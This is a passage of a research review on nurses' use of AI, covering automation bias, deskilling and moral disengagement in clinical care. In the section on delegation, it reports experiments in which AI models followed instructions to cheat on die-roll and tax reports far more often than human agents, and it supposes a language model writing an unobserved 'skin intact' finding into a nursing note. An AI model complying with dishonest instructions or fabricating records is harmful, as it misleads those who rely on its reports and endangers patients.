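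Physicians sometimes cut their search short in the same way. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for simulated patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians saw the results of a clinical trial and then an AI model's prediction for the individual patient. When the two conflicted, most switched to the treatment the model supported, often before reading anything about its training or testing. Those who did read this information rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe what they had read.

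Some of those switches may have been sensible. In eight of the 12 scenarios, the trial would have excluded the patient as too unwell, so its results were a poor guide. But in four of those eight, the model's training data did not include similar patients either, and a physician had to read further to find that out.

In the breast-screening study, the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI influenced where they looked as well as what they concluded.

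Divided attention is a different problem. A nurse with several patients may leave one to the software while she deals with another. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Many nurses work under all three conditions.

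People follow wrong advice even when they have time to think. Wrong recommendations still influenced participants after Kücking and colleagues removed workload and time pressure. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did not abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure, although their errors were larger. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 49% for those without a limit, though the two groups read different cases. Divided attention probably matters more for errors of omission, which these experiments hardly tested.

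The remaining explanation is deference to authority. A nurse may follow the AI because she assumes that it, or the hospital that installed it, knows better than she does. If machines had a special authority, their advice should be more persuasive than the same advice from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under either label. The physicians may still have been deferring to expertise in general, since both labels suggested it.

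We would then expect people with more expertise to defer less. In the German wound study, participants with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. However, training also makes errors easier to see, so we can't tell how much of this difference comes from deferring less. Adam Hart was under pressure from a charge nurse and a protocol, and none of these experiments included either.

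Anchoring and reduced search have the best support so far, at least for wrong advice that appears on a screen. They also need different remedies. A reminder to check the chart might help a nurse who has stopped looking at it, but it would do little for one who has read the whole chart with the AI's score already in mind.

### Does long use weaken an experienced nurse's skill?

Automation bias occurs while people are using an AI system, so a nurse could follow wrong advice on her first day with the software without having lost any skill. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, would show up when the system is unavailable. A nurse who has used an accurate system for years could make few errors with it but struggle when it goes down.

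The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from physicians, in a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced physicians performed without the software. In the three months before it was introduced, the physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

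A fall of that size matters because finding adenomas early helps to prevent cancer. But the study had no comparison group of physicians who never used the software, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the change. It also doesn't show whether the physicians lost the ability to find adenomas or only the habit of looking carefully. Someone used to a prompt may look less carefully without one, and might recover within a few days of being told about the lapse.

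The loss of skill also has to be weighed against the software's benefits. In a separate randomised trial of similar software, the detection rate was 54.8% with it and 40.4% without. A hospital that always used such software could therefore detect more overall, even if its physicians became worse at working alone. This argument is weaker for nurses' alerts, because nurses often have to work without a useful score, as they may with Epic's sepsis model in a patient's first hour.

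There is little comparable evidence about nurses. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a 2026 systematic review, found that much of the research on AI in nursing consists of one-time surveys, interviews, tests of prototypes and short-term studies. None of these can show a gradual loss of skill.

Some studies report that nurses worry about how AI affects their judgement. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals who said they had used AI-related tools, and interviewed 14. Some interviewees worried about overreliance, but the researchers had no records of how much anyone used the tools. Their decision-making questionnaire measured whether nurses leaned towards intuition or analysis, not how good their decisions were. In *Intention to Use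 Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, based on interviews with 17 nurses, participants also feared that AI would erode their competence. These fears may be well founded, but they do not show what happens to nurses' judgement when the AI is wrong.

The colonoscopy result may not apply to nursing. Finding adenomas is a single visual task with a countable result, and the software assists with exactly that task. Nurses recognise deterioration through sight, touch and conversation as well as numbers. As long as they keep examining patients, they keep practising many of these skills, whatever the software displays.

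The part most at risk may be deciding which patients need attention. Research on airline pilots who had flown mostly on autopilot found that their hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, while they had become much worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and the next steps. By analogy, a nurse might keep her skill at inserting a line but get out of practice at noticing, without a list, which of her patients is getting worse. A hospital could test this by giving nurses the same kind of unassisted cases before it introduces an alert and again a year later, with nurses on wards that have no alert as a comparison. (Whether nurses also lose moral skill is a separate question.)

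### Can new nurses learn their judgement with AI?

A new nurse who always sees a risk score before she enters the room may never learn to recognise a patient who is about to get worse. Her performance might look excellent while the software is on, so neither she nor her manager would have reason to suspect a gap. An experienced nurse who is out of practice could presumably recover the skill with a few weeks of work, but a new nurse would have to learn it from the beginning.

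This would also make automation bias worse. In the German wound study, people who were better at judging wounds on their own agreed with fewer of the AI's errors. Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists, who could gain most from such a system, are also most likely to follow it when it is wrong. A nurse who depended on AI throughout her training would lack the knowledge she needs to catch its mistakes.

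AI may also help teach judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that AI improved nursing students' critical thinking, with a standardised mean difference of 0.43. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student who learned with AI would score higher than about two thirds of those who learned without it. The reviewers suggest that AI saves students from having to look up facts, prompts them to reflect through repeated exchanges and helps them find gaps in their knowledge. They attribute the benefit to structured use of AI, and say that students need training in questioning its output.

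One of the nurses interviewed in China disagreed, saying of AI, "It can be a tool, but it cannot be a teacher." The two sides may partly have different uses of AI in mind. A chatbot that asks a student what she would check next makes her practise clinical reasoning, while a risk score gives her the conclusion before she has done any. Evidence that such chatbots help students is therefore not evidence that risk scores are harmless.

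Better scores at the end of a course also don't show how well students will judge patients later without AI. To find out, researchers would have to train one group of new nurses with AI and another without it, then test both with the software switched off. Until someone does this in nursing, most of the evidence on whether AI teaches new nurses or keeps them from learning will be indirect.

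## What is moral disengagement, and how does it occur in nursing?

In moral disengagement, a person acts against her own standards but thinks about the act in a way that makes it seem acceptable. This is a different problem from the one in the experiments above, where most people who followed wrong AI advice seem to have believed it. They misjudged patients, but nothing suggests they did anything they thought was wrong.

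The theory of moral disengagement comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who described its mechanisms in a 1990 chapter on terrorism and treated them as something ordinary people use too. In his account, people watch what they do, judge it against their standards, and feel self-respect or guilt as a result. They usually hold back from doing wrong because they can foresee the guilt. A nurse tempted to chart a blood pressure she never took may decide against it, even if nobody would find out, because she knows she would feel guilty.

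This restraint doesn't always work. People can keep a standard and still switch off self-blame for a particular act. A nurse might sincerely tell a student never to make up a blood pressure reading, then make one up herself at 4 a.m. without feeling like a hypocrite. Teaching her the rule again would probably do little good, because she already believes in it.

### The eight mechanisms

Bandura described eight mechanisms by which people avoid blaming themselves. Suppose a patient recovering from a hip operation is due pain relief at 10 p.m. His nurse has time to give it but lets him wait until midnight. Each mechanism would give her a different way to feel fine about the delay.

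| Mechanism | How it works | What the nurse might think |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Gives the act a worthy purpose | "Waiting will stop him depending on the drug." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a milder name | "I'm spacing out his doses." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "On my last ward he'd have waited until morning." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to an authority | "The manager told us to finish our charting first." |
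| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over a group | "Three of us heard his call bell." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or shrinks the harm | "He's probably asleep by now." |
| Dehumanisation | Reduces the person to a thing or a category | "The hip in bed six is buzzing again." |
| Attribution of blame | Makes the harm the victim's own fault | "He'd have had it by now if he weren't so rude." |

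The first three mechanisms change how the nurse sees the act. Displacement and diffusion of responsibility change how she sees her own part in it, distortion of consequences changes how she sees its effects, and the last two change how she sees the patient.

Some of these thoughts may be true. The manager may really have told the nurses to finish their charting. The thought becomes disengagement when it stops the nurse from asking whether she should get up and give the medicine.

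*Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* (Bjärehed & Bjärehed, 2026) applies the theory to wards where staff have to keep patients from hurting themselves. Staff may watch a patient day and night. They can call this "observation", note that it is milder than restraints, and stop questioning it because it keeps the patient safe. Patients in earlier research described constant supervision as coercive. But close watching is sometimes necessary, so the practice alone doesn't show that anyone has disengaged. Disengagement depends on whether staff still consider how the watching affects the patient and whether something less intrusive would work.

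Bjärehed and Bjärehed also suggest that the process can reinforce itself. A patient who feels dismissed may withdraw or become more distressed, and staff may take this as proof that she needs firmer handling. If they repeat this treatment often enough, it becomes the ward's routine, and new staff learn it as normal care. The article is a theoretical analysis and doesn't test whether this happens.

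### Delegation or displacement?

Hospitals couldn't function if nurses refused to follow rules that other people wrote. A nurse who gives insulin according to a protocol relies on people who studied the question for longer than she can during a shift. Following a protocol, carrying out a doctor's order, and leaving a task to a colleague whose job it is are not moral failures.

Bjärehed and Bjärehed hold that nurses displace responsibility onto a protocol when "reference to institutional authority ends rather than supports moral deliberation." Suppose two nurses are each about to give insulin to a patient who has not touched dinner. Giving insulin without food raises the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. One nurse checks the protocol for patients who aren't eating, finds that it allows a reduced dose, and gives that. The other sees the full tray, feels uneasy, and tells herself that the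 protocol has already decided. Only the second has displaced responsibility, although both would say that they followed the protocol.

The two might have given the same dose, in which case their charts would look identical. They differ in whether a good reason to stop would have stopped them, which makes displacement hard to detect from outside. In Adam Hart's account of the sepsis flag, the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. We can't tell from his account whether she stopped thinking once she had a rule to cite, or weighed his warning and judged the woman's low blood pressure to be the greater danger.

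Clear delegation may strengthen responsibility. Bjärehed and Bjärehed cite a study of inpatient care for self-injury in which nurses and psychiatrists described having more autonomy and responsibility when their roles were well defined. Diffusion of responsibility seems more likely when a team agrees on a plan but assigns nobody to check how the patient is doing under it.

A nurse can also be right that she had no choice. If she has to stay with a patient who has stopped breathing, the late pain relief in the next room isn't her fault, and saying so is not displacement of responsibility. She may still be responsible for smaller things within her power, such as asking a colleague to give the medicine and recording the true time.

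### Moral distress, burnout and honest mistakes

A late dose looks the same on the chart whether it results from moral disengagement, moral distress, automation bias, a simple error or burnout, which is prolonged work strain characterised mainly by emotional exhaustion.

| | Why the dose was late | What the nurse thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement | She could have given it but let it wait | It was acceptable |
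| Moral distress | An emergency kept her from giving it | It was wrong, and she couldn't prevent it |
| Burnout | She was too exhausted to keep up | She may feel guilty, or feel very little |
| Automation bias | The software didn't list it, and she didn't check the prescription | She thought no dose was due |
| Plain error | She misread the time | She thought she was on time |

Moral distress and moral disengagement are close to opposites. A distressed nurse suffers over something she couldn't prevent, while a disengaged nurse is at ease with something she could have prevented. But distress might lead to disengagement, because a nurse who goes home upset about late doses every night has a strong motive to decide that they don't matter much.

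Burnout can accompany either of them. *Exploring the Relation Between Nursing Workload and Moral Distress, Burnout, and Turnover* (2025), a study of intensive care nurses in Latvia, found a correlation of 0.36 between moral distress and burnout. Differences in one therefore account for only about 13% of the differences in the other, so many nurses must have had a lot of one without much of the other.

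The distinctions matter because these problems have different remedies. A clearer label might prevent the misread time, and an extra nurse might prevent the moral distress. An ethics lecture would help with neither, and the distressed nurse could reasonably find it insulting.

### A questionnaire for nurses

The usual measure comes from Fida, Tramontano and colleagues (2015), in *Nurse Moral Disengagement*. They asked 60 Italian nurses on a master's course to list unethical things they had done or seen at work, then to give the most plausible justification for each. Their answers covered every mechanism except dehumanisation. Dehumanisation may be rare in nursing, or the nurses may not have wanted to voice such thoughts in front of classmates.

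The researchers turned the answers into 22 statements, for example that turning off call bells is all right if it makes for a quieter night, or that a missed medicine isn't serious if the patient isn't harmed. Then 434 nurses in three Italian cities rated each statement from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (strongly agree).

Nearly all the nurses rejected most of the 22 statements, and the median answer was 1 on 21 of them. The average answers add up to about 29 on a scale from 22 to 110. Nurses who agreed more with the statements also reported somewhat more misconduct at work, such as stealing or deliberately doing a task wrongly (standardised coefficients of about 0.3), and reported giving colleagues less voluntary help.

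The one statement with a higher median, and an average of 2.32, was that you can't blame a nurse for occasionally giving late care when the hospital is short of staff. On this scale, agreement counts as displacement of responsibility, but many people would call the statement true. A nurse who agrees may be excusing herself, or she may have a fair view of how much one person can do for twelve patients.

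The questionnaire also doesn't separate the mechanisms. Fida and colleagues tried dividing the answers into four and seven groups, but neither grouping made sense, and a single dimension fitted best. People who accept one kind of excuse apparently tend to accept the others. This fits the idea of a general tendency to disengage, but gives little support to studies that use the questionnaire to identify nurses' most common mechanism.

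### Intensive care, emergency and student nurses

Recent studies have linked disengagement to exhaustion, moral distress and bad management. *Emotional exhaustion and psychological well-being as predictors of moral disengagement* (Sheikhi, Soleimani and colleagues, 2026) reports the link to exhaustion, based on a survey of 203 of the 222 eligible final-year nursing students at an Iranian university. The students worked in hospitals without an instructor constantly beside them. They averaged 45 on Fida's scale.

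Students who were more exhausted scored higher on every part of the scale. Exhaustion correlated most strongly with displacing and diffusing responsibility (0.47), followed by reinterpreting the act (0.41), minimising its consequences (0.34) and dehumanising or blaming the patient (0.31). Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that self-restraint takes mental energy, and that excuses such as "it's the workload" or "the doctor decided" take very little.

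The study's main statistical model makes the difference look larger than it is. Each extra point of exhaustion went with 0.68 more points on the questions about responsibility and 0.43 more on those about the act. But nine questions covered responsibility and seven covered the act, so the increases per question were about 0.075 and 0.062. The gap between the correlations of 0.47 and 0.41 is also small enough to arise by chance in a sample of this size, although the gap between 0.47 and 0.31 is not. So exhaustion probably goes more with shifting responsibility than with blaming patients, but the study doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

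A simpler explanation is that exhausted students may be the ones on the worst-staffed wards, where staffing is more often the real cause of a delay.

Students who had not freely chosen nursing had higher moral disengagement scores, as did men. Students who felt they were still growing as people had lower scores.

Emergency nurses had somewhat lower scores than the students. In *Association Between Organizational Bullying, Moral Distress, and Disengagement Among Emergency Department Nurses*, Besharaty, Jackson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 266 nurses in Ilam, a poor border province of Iran, and found an average score of 39. The three averages (29 for Italian nurses, 39 for Iranian emergency nurses and 45 for Iranian students) don't establish that students disengage most, because the studies used different translations more than a decade apart, and the researchers in Ilam had not fully validated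 theirs.

In Ilam, moral disengagement correlated weakly with being bullied at work (0.24) and strongly with moral distress (0.65). The second correlation is surprising because disengagement should reduce guilt and therefore distress. Perhaps distress comes first and disengagement only partly relieves it, as Besharaty and colleagues believe, or poor conditions on the same wards may produce both. The findings warrant caution because the paper reports two different averages for moral distress and calls differences by age and hospital type significant despite p-values of 0.20 and 0.40, which are above the usual 0.05 threshold.

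Managers may influence moral disengagement more than bullying does. In *The Impact of Exploitative Leadership and Moral Disengagement on Nurses’ Work Withdrawal*, Abou Zeid, Al-Sabeely and Ibrahim (2025) surveyed 223 Saudi nurses, nearly all under 31, using a general eight-question scale instead of Fida's. Nurses who thought their leaders took credit for others' work, manipulated staff and put themselves first were much more likely to accept excuses for unethical acts (a standardised coefficient of 0.62). Disengagement had only a weak link with neglecting work (0.20), about half as strong as the direct link between bad leadership and neglect (0.42).

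Interviews give a better idea of what nurses tell themselves. Khanipour-Kencha, Jackson and Bahramnezhad (2025) interviewed 20 intensive care nurses in Iran for *Concept analysis of moral disengagement among nurses in the intensive care unit*. One nurse silenced the ward telephone so that relatives' calls wouldn't take time from a critically ill patient. Another said "I like my cleverness" about routinely reporting patients' level of consciousness as lower than it was, so that families would be less likely to complain if the patient died.

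The most serious case involved a dying man whose elderly father was paying for his care. The nurse turned the ventilator's oxygen down to 21%, the level in ordinary air, and did not pursue further invasive treatment. The nurse spent that time on the patient in the next bed, who went home three days later.

Most of these are moral justifications, and several have some merit, since the patient in the next bed, for example, did need care. That may be why the nurses described such acts without apparent shame. A general reminder to be ethical might not influence them because they thought they were already being ethical. Other nurses may rely on different excuses. Sheikhi and colleagues report that a 2025 study by He and colleagues found that blaming was the most common mechanism among Chinese intensive care nurses.

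### Cause or excuse?

All these surveys rely on self-report, and disengagement is unusually hard to study this way. Nurses may hide views that make them look bad, even on an anonymous form. A deeper problem is that, in Bandura's theory, people disengage only in particular situations. A rested nurse filling in a questionnaire has no act to excuse. She may sincerely reject the statement that missed care will be done on the next shift anyway, then think exactly that at the end of a bad night. Low scores could therefore mean that disengagement is rare or that the surveys miss it.

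A harder objection is that the excuses may follow the act rather than cause it. A nurse might skip a check because she is tired, feel bad, and only then decide that the check didn't matter. Khanipour-Kencha and colleagues call excusing an act afterwards "neutralisation" and reserve "moral disengagement" for justifying it in advance. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to their interviews, which took place after the events, when a nurse could easily mistake a later excuse for an earlier reason.

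One of their interviewees doesn't fit either description well. This nurse sometimes worded the record of a delayed medicine so that nobody would be blamed, both for protection from disciplinary warnings and for peace of mind, but said, "I know this isn't fully ethical". Somebody who still sees the act as wrong has not fully disengaged, and fear of punishment may be enough to explain the behaviour without the theory.

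Surveys that question each nurse only once can't show whether disengagement comes before misconduct or after it. Better evidence comes from outside hospital wards. In a 1975 laboratory experiment, Bandura and two colleagues found that people punished others more harshly when they shared responsibility with a group, and when they had heard the victims described in dehumanising terms. The researchers set those conditions beforehand, so the harshness can't have caused them. A later study led by Roberta Fida surveyed Italian nursing students three times and found that disengagement and academic cheating reinforced each other over time. If the same holds on a ward, an excuse a nurse invents to feel better about one late dose could make it easier to give the next one late.

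Using the concept too freely is also risky. Nurses need some emotional distance to work with suffering people, and Bjärehed and Bjärehed warn that disengagement can be hard to distinguish from healthy coping or a justified limit. A manager who has read about displacement of responsibility might see it in every complaint about staffing. A complaint could be an excuse, but the manager, who is usually responsible for the roster, would have to check it to find out.

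## Does relying on AI lead nurses to disengage morally?

No published study appears to have measured moral disengagement in nurses who use AI. The claim that AI encourages it comes from Bandura's theory and from experiments in which other people rolled dice, monitored drones or imagined working in a bank. Some of those experiments support the claim, but others suggest the opposite.

### The argument from theory

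Several writers have made parts of the argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system gives a nurse something that looks like an authority to defer to.
2. It spreads a decision over more parties, such as the developer, the hospital that set the alert threshold and the nurse who responds.
3. It puts a score or a summary between her and the patient, so she sees less of what her decision does to him.
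4. People blame themselves less when they can attribute an act to an authority, share it with others or avoid seeing its effects.
5. People who expect less self-blame are more willing to act against their own standards.
6. So nurses who rely on AI will more often act against their own standards without blaming themselves.

Even if all the premises are true, the effect could be too small to matter, or some benefit of AI could outweigh it.

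An early version of this idea appears in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), which was mainly about weapons. Cummings used the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated recommendation that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. The buffer is the screen or score itself, which may then lead the person using it to disengage morally.

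Cummings's hospital example was APACHE, a tool for judging when further treatment of a very sick patient would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation. But if its advice was usually right, overworked staff might start to follow it by default, and then tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support. Cummings imagined this remark rather than reporting one a clinician had made.

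Cummings relied on Stanley Milgram's experiments as evidence for the effect of distance. In these experiments, people were told to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's figures, 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when he was elsewhere and they had no contact with him. A nurse who watches patients from a remote centre is in a position somewhat like that of the people who had no contact, but a bedside nurse can usually see her patients, whatever software she uses.

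In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Mensch and Ochasi apply Bandura's theory to current AI. They argue that AI is most likely to activate moral justification, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, disregard for consequences, and dehumanisation. They reached this list by reasoning and had no data on nurses.

### What disengagement might look like on a ward

Suppose an early warning system shows a green icon for an elderly patient. At 2 a.m. her daughter tells the nurse that her mother "isn't herself". The nurse believes she ought to check on the patient and has time to do so, but stays at the desk.

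A nurse might displace responsibility for a decision onto the software by telling herself that it rated the patient low risk. She might diffuse responsibility by thinking that staff at the remote monitoring centre are watching too. If the hospital calls less frequent checks "risk-based observation", the term gives her a euphemism. If the icon is still green at 4 a.m., she might take this as proof that no harm was done, although it may be green only because nobody has entered new readings. If she thinks of a patient with a score of 22 as "the 22 in bed nine", she may be starting to see the score instead of the person, though the phrase could also be harmless shorthand.

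Another nurse might believe the icon and see no reason to look. She would leave the patient alone for just as long because she overtrusted the system, but she would not have acted against her own standards. A record of which patients got a visit would look the same for both nurses.

### Do people feel less responsible when AI is involved?

People may not feel that they caused something they told a computer to do. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes instinctively feeling that one caused an outcome from judging, on reflection, that one did. In its experiments, people had no instinctive feeling of control over the results of their commands to a computer. A nurse who responds to an alert is in a different position, because the software prompts her and she then performs the action herself.

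Clinicians' feelings about responsibility can also differ from their judgements about it. The German GP trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* agreed that "The LLM said so" would not justify a clinical decision, but they also described feeling relieved when a language model supported them. Several thought this relief could be misleading. They still judged themselves responsible, so this is not yet moral disengagement. The relief may be how disengagement starts, or it may be the ordinary comfort of a second opinion.

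How much choice the software leaves people seems to matter. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Depending on the group, the software left six, four, two or only one action available. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. They could reject the one action, but that would not have saved the drone, so they were probably right to feel less responsible, and this was not moral disengagement.

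Most clinical alerts leave nurses several options, including going to see the patient, so on this evidence alerts should not reduce nurses' sense of responsibility much. Software they can't override might do so, and some nurses in the National Nurses United survey said they couldn't change the scores their software produced. However, Faas and colleagues studied members of the public in a simulation with no real consequences, and their software never removed the right answer in the first nine rounds.

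Some evidence suggests that people take more responsibility for mistakes when they work with AI, rather than using it as a scapegoat. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a total of about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. When participants imagined themselves on the team, they took seven to ten points more responsibility on a 100-point scale if their teammate was an AI than if it was a person. In the first experiment, the averages were 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one.

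Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits that others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. The participants faced no consequences for accepting responsibility, because the mistake was imaginary. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

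A bigger problem for applying this to nurses is that the experiments compared an AI teammate with a human one, and no participants imagined working alone. On a ward, an alert is usually an addition to the charge nurse, the physician and the protocol, not a replacement for a colleague. A nurse could therefore feel less responsible with the alert than without it, even if an AI is harder to blame than a person.

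Observers seem to see AI in a similar way. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, but punished the person who had followed the advice about equally in both cases. A nurse who expects colleagues to accept "the AI told me" may find that they don't. (Who has to answer for the harm in law is a separate question.)

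Telling clinicians that they share responsibility with an AI's developers may make them less careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups of 24. Three groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. Physicians in all four groups diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis for each and could then change their own if the two differed.

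Physicians who read that responsibility was equal got 49.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the group with no statement, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The groups differed more clearly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The average gap between the two was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for physicians who read that responsibility was equal, compared with 0.15 for those with no statement. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility did about as well as those with no statement.

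This fits diffusion of responsibility, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The fourth group, whose physicians were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% of its diagnoses right. The equal-responsibility group changed its diagnoses about as often, so it seems to have been worse at choosing when to defer to the AI, rather than simply deferring more often.

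### Dishonesty when people delegate to AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, Nature) provides the best evidence that AI can lower people's standards. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents.

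In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule the participant wrote for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data the participant chose | about 50% |
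| A machine, with a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

To cheat with a written rule, a participant has to spell out the lie, for example "if the roll is a two, report a six", whereas the dial lets them cheat without stating it. The 15% figure may exaggerate the change, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as a partial cheat. But the main results held when they analysed the reported numbers instead.

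It is less clear that people behave worse because the delegate is a machine. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no significant difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a similar experiment about tax, described in the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues found that people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter much more than whether a human or a machine receives it.

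The larger difference was in how often agents followed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of them, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models, including GPT-4, followed about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Newer models have since replaced all four and may respond differently.

Köbis and colleagues relate their results to theories of moral disengagement. They asked participants many questions about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions, but not that they do so because they expect to feel less guilt.

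The participants' situation doesn't look much like that of a nurse answering a sepsis alert. She isn't instructing the software, she earns nothing by following it, and her decision affects a patient she can see. A manager who tells staffing software to minimise overtime is closer to the participant with the dial, because the software might leave a ward dangerously short of nurses without the manager having asked for that.

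For nurses, the closest example is documentation. Suppose a nurse has listened to a patient's breathing but not looked at his skin, and asks a language model to "write up a full assessment". If the draft includes "skin intact", she can sign it without having typed anything false. The model might well produce this note, even though a student nurse might refuse to write it.

An alert is more like advice than delegation. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) concludes that people choosing between honesty and money will use AI advice to justify lying, and that transparency about the algorithm is not enough to stop them. Money seldom tempts nurses in this way, but an exhausted nurse who suspects she should be checking on a patient could use a green icon to justify resting for ten minutes.

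### Evidence from people who build or use AI

The nearest study in health care, *Not in my AI* by Nichol, Halley and colleagues, examined moral engagement and disengagement among developers of predictive software for hospitals. According to Mensch and Ochasi's description of the results, many of the developers put a "moral distance" between their work and any harm it might do.

*Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* cites a study in which nurses were generally unsure who is ultimately responsible when AI contributes to a decision. Uncertainty is not an excuse, and a nurse could respond to it by checking more carefully. But if developers expect clinicians to catch errors and clinicians expect developers to prevent them, some errors will get past both.

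Causation could also run the other way, with people who make excuses easily relying more on AI. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* followed Chinese university students through four surveys. Those who scored higher on moral disengagement were later more dependent on AI for their studies (standardised coefficient 0.36, or 0.21 after allowing for habits of use and creative use). Some questions about disengagement overlapped statistically with those about dependence, which may have inflated the link.

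*Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* likewise treats disengagement as a cause of unethical AI use. If this is also true of nurses, those who use AI heavily could score as more disengaged in a survey even if AI had not made them so. To tell whether AI contributes to disengagement, researchers would have to measure disengagement before nurses started using AI.

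### Other explanations for the same behaviour

A nurse who follows wrong advice may still be morally engaged. She may simply have misjudged the patient, as participants in the Ohio State experiment seem to have done.

Misjudgement and carelessness are not always easy to tell apart. Cummings cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which some people had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator. They followed fewer wrong recommendations than the other participants and missed fewer problems that the automation had not flagged. Some automation bias therefore goes away when people expect to answer for their work. This doesn't show that the others had morally disengaged, because people can pay more attention just because they expect questions. But it does suggest that responsibility affects how carefully people look at the evidence, as well as how they feel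 afterwards.

AI might also increase nurses' moral distress, for instance when a protocol makes them follow a recommendation they disagree with. In the Romanian survey, nurses with more moral distress were more inclined to override AI. Adam Hart refused to give the fluids, but he might have felt terrible if he had given in. A nurse who is distressed in the first month could still become disengaged by the twelfth, and a single survey would detect only one of these states.

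Working conditions may explain more of nurses' moral disengagement than software does. Abou Zeid and colleagues describe how self-serving leaders could trigger several of Bandura's mechanisms without any AI. A manager who keeps stressing documentation targets makes missed care look unavoidable. In a strict hierarchy, nurses can blame a bad decision on their leader, the workload or short staffing. If the manager plays down the harm, nurses can play it down too.

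Compulsory extra work may have a similar effect. *How do compulsory citizenship behaviors affect moral disengagement in organizations?* reports that nurses whose managers forced them to do tasks outside their role were more morally disengaged, partly because they were angry with the organisation. Exhaustion may also contribute, since the Iranian students who were more exhausted also accepted more excuses.

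On a ward like this, AI might only replace nurses' old excuse with a new one. A nurse who used to say "the manager told us to finish our charting" would now say "the system had him as low risk", and patients would get the same care as before. A hospital could check for this. If AI only changes the excuse, nurses will mention the software more after it arrives, but they should miss about as much care without good reason as before. If the argument from theory is right, they will miss more.

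If documentation really does keep nurses from their patients, AI software that cut it substantially would give them less of an excuse for a missed check.

### Loss of moral skill

A nurse might also lose the ability to notice that a decision raises an ethical question. This differs from moral disengagement, in which she notices the problem and finds a way not to mind. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised an early version of this worry in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), where she argued that the debate about care robots should consider their effects on caregivers as well as on the people receiving care. Caring for someone can develop moral qualities in the carer, and a robot that takes over the work might remove that opportunity.

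In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) widened this into a general hypothesis, with examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. On this view, people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character. If technology removes opportunities to practise those skills, people could lose them just as they lose technical skills.

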